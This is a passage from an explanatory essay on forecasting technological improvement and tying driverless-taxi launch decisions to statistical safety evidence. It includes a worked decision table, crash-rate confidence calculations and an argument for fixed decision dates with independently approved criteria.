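The plan that needed ten doublings in 200 months could therefore take from about 11 years to more than 30. Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes a known value of K, which the team has only five changes to estimate from. METR calls each of the trends in its comparison of fields "fairly noisy", and its Tesla trend also covers only a few years. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, so a team that applies their formula to failure rates assumes that failure rates behave similarly.

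Forecasters can track experience instead of time. Wright's law, for example, relates a product's cost to how many units companies have made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasting with Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than extrapolating costs over time, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

Some technologies have no performance record. For these, Singh, Triulzi and Magee proposed in 2021 that forecasters estimate improvement rates from how central a field's patents are in the patent citation network. Such a rate describes a whole field, so a team could use it to judge whether the rate in its plan is plausible, but not to determine its own current failure rate or target.

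### A worked plan

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in four districts of one city. It could tie each decision to evidence, as in the table below. The human rate here is the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles from Waymo's comparison:

| Decision | Evidence required | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the streets with safety drivers | Every group of simulated scenarios meets its target | Stay on a closed course |
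| Run 50 cars with nobody inside | At most two would-be injury crashes in 2 million supervised miles, and a Good–Turing estimate under 10% for serious failures | Drop a district or keep the drivers |
| Carry passengers | No injury crash in 800,000 driverless miles, at most one in 1.3 million, or at most two in 1.7 million | Stop and review the safety case |
| Add freeways | 3,000 approaches to closed work zones without entering one | Stay on city streets |

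The count of would-be crashes comes from simulating each takeover. Two would-be crashes in 2 million miles would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.2 per million miles, which is better than the human rate if the simulator is accurate. The freeway test counts approaches to closed work zones, a figure missing from Waymo's defence of its cars. If the cars made 3,000 approaches without entering a closed zone, the 3/n rule would show with the same confidence that they enter one less than once in 1,000 approaches.

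The planners can also use the passenger decision to estimate a range of dates. If each of the 50 cars drives 100 miles a day, the fleet will cover 800,000 miles in about five months and 1.7 million in eleven. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 59% chance of passing at five months and a 92% chance by eleven. The company could use these figures to decide when to lease a depot.

Checking the record three times makes the test easier to pass by luck. A fleet no safer than human drivers would pass about 9% of the time, even though each check on its own has a 5% error rate. The company can accept that risk or require more miles, but it should choose before the first car goes out.

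### The case for fixed dates

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) commits Waymo to expanding when its evidence supports it. Few businesses can set their schedules entirely that way, because factories need orders months ahead, and staff and investors want to know when there will be income. A deadline also makes slow progress harder to hide. A team that can always ask for another million miles of driving may never admit that its project has stalled.

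Waiting can also lead to deaths, since people keep driving in the meantime. If a service as safe as Waymo's would drive 10 million miles a year, delaying it by a year would allow about 31 injury crashes that it would have prevented. But launching on schedule with cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 38 extra injury crashes that year. Koopman and Wagner accept that companies will have to release cars before they have conclusive proof of safety, but they reject the argument that a company can set low standards at launch because later updates will fix the bugs.

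The company can get most of the benefits of a deadline by fixing the decision date and using the evidence available then to decide how much to launch. On 1 June, for example, it might open all four districts, open one with 50 cars, or keep its safety drivers. Suppliers and staff would know when to expect an answer. Managers would be tempted to relax the criteria as the date approached, so any change should require approval from someone who is not responsible for the launch.

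The company should also decide in advance what would make it close the project or choose a much smaller service area. It could recalculate its doubling time every six months and act if, in two reviews in a row, even the early end of the forecast range falls after the date its money runs out.
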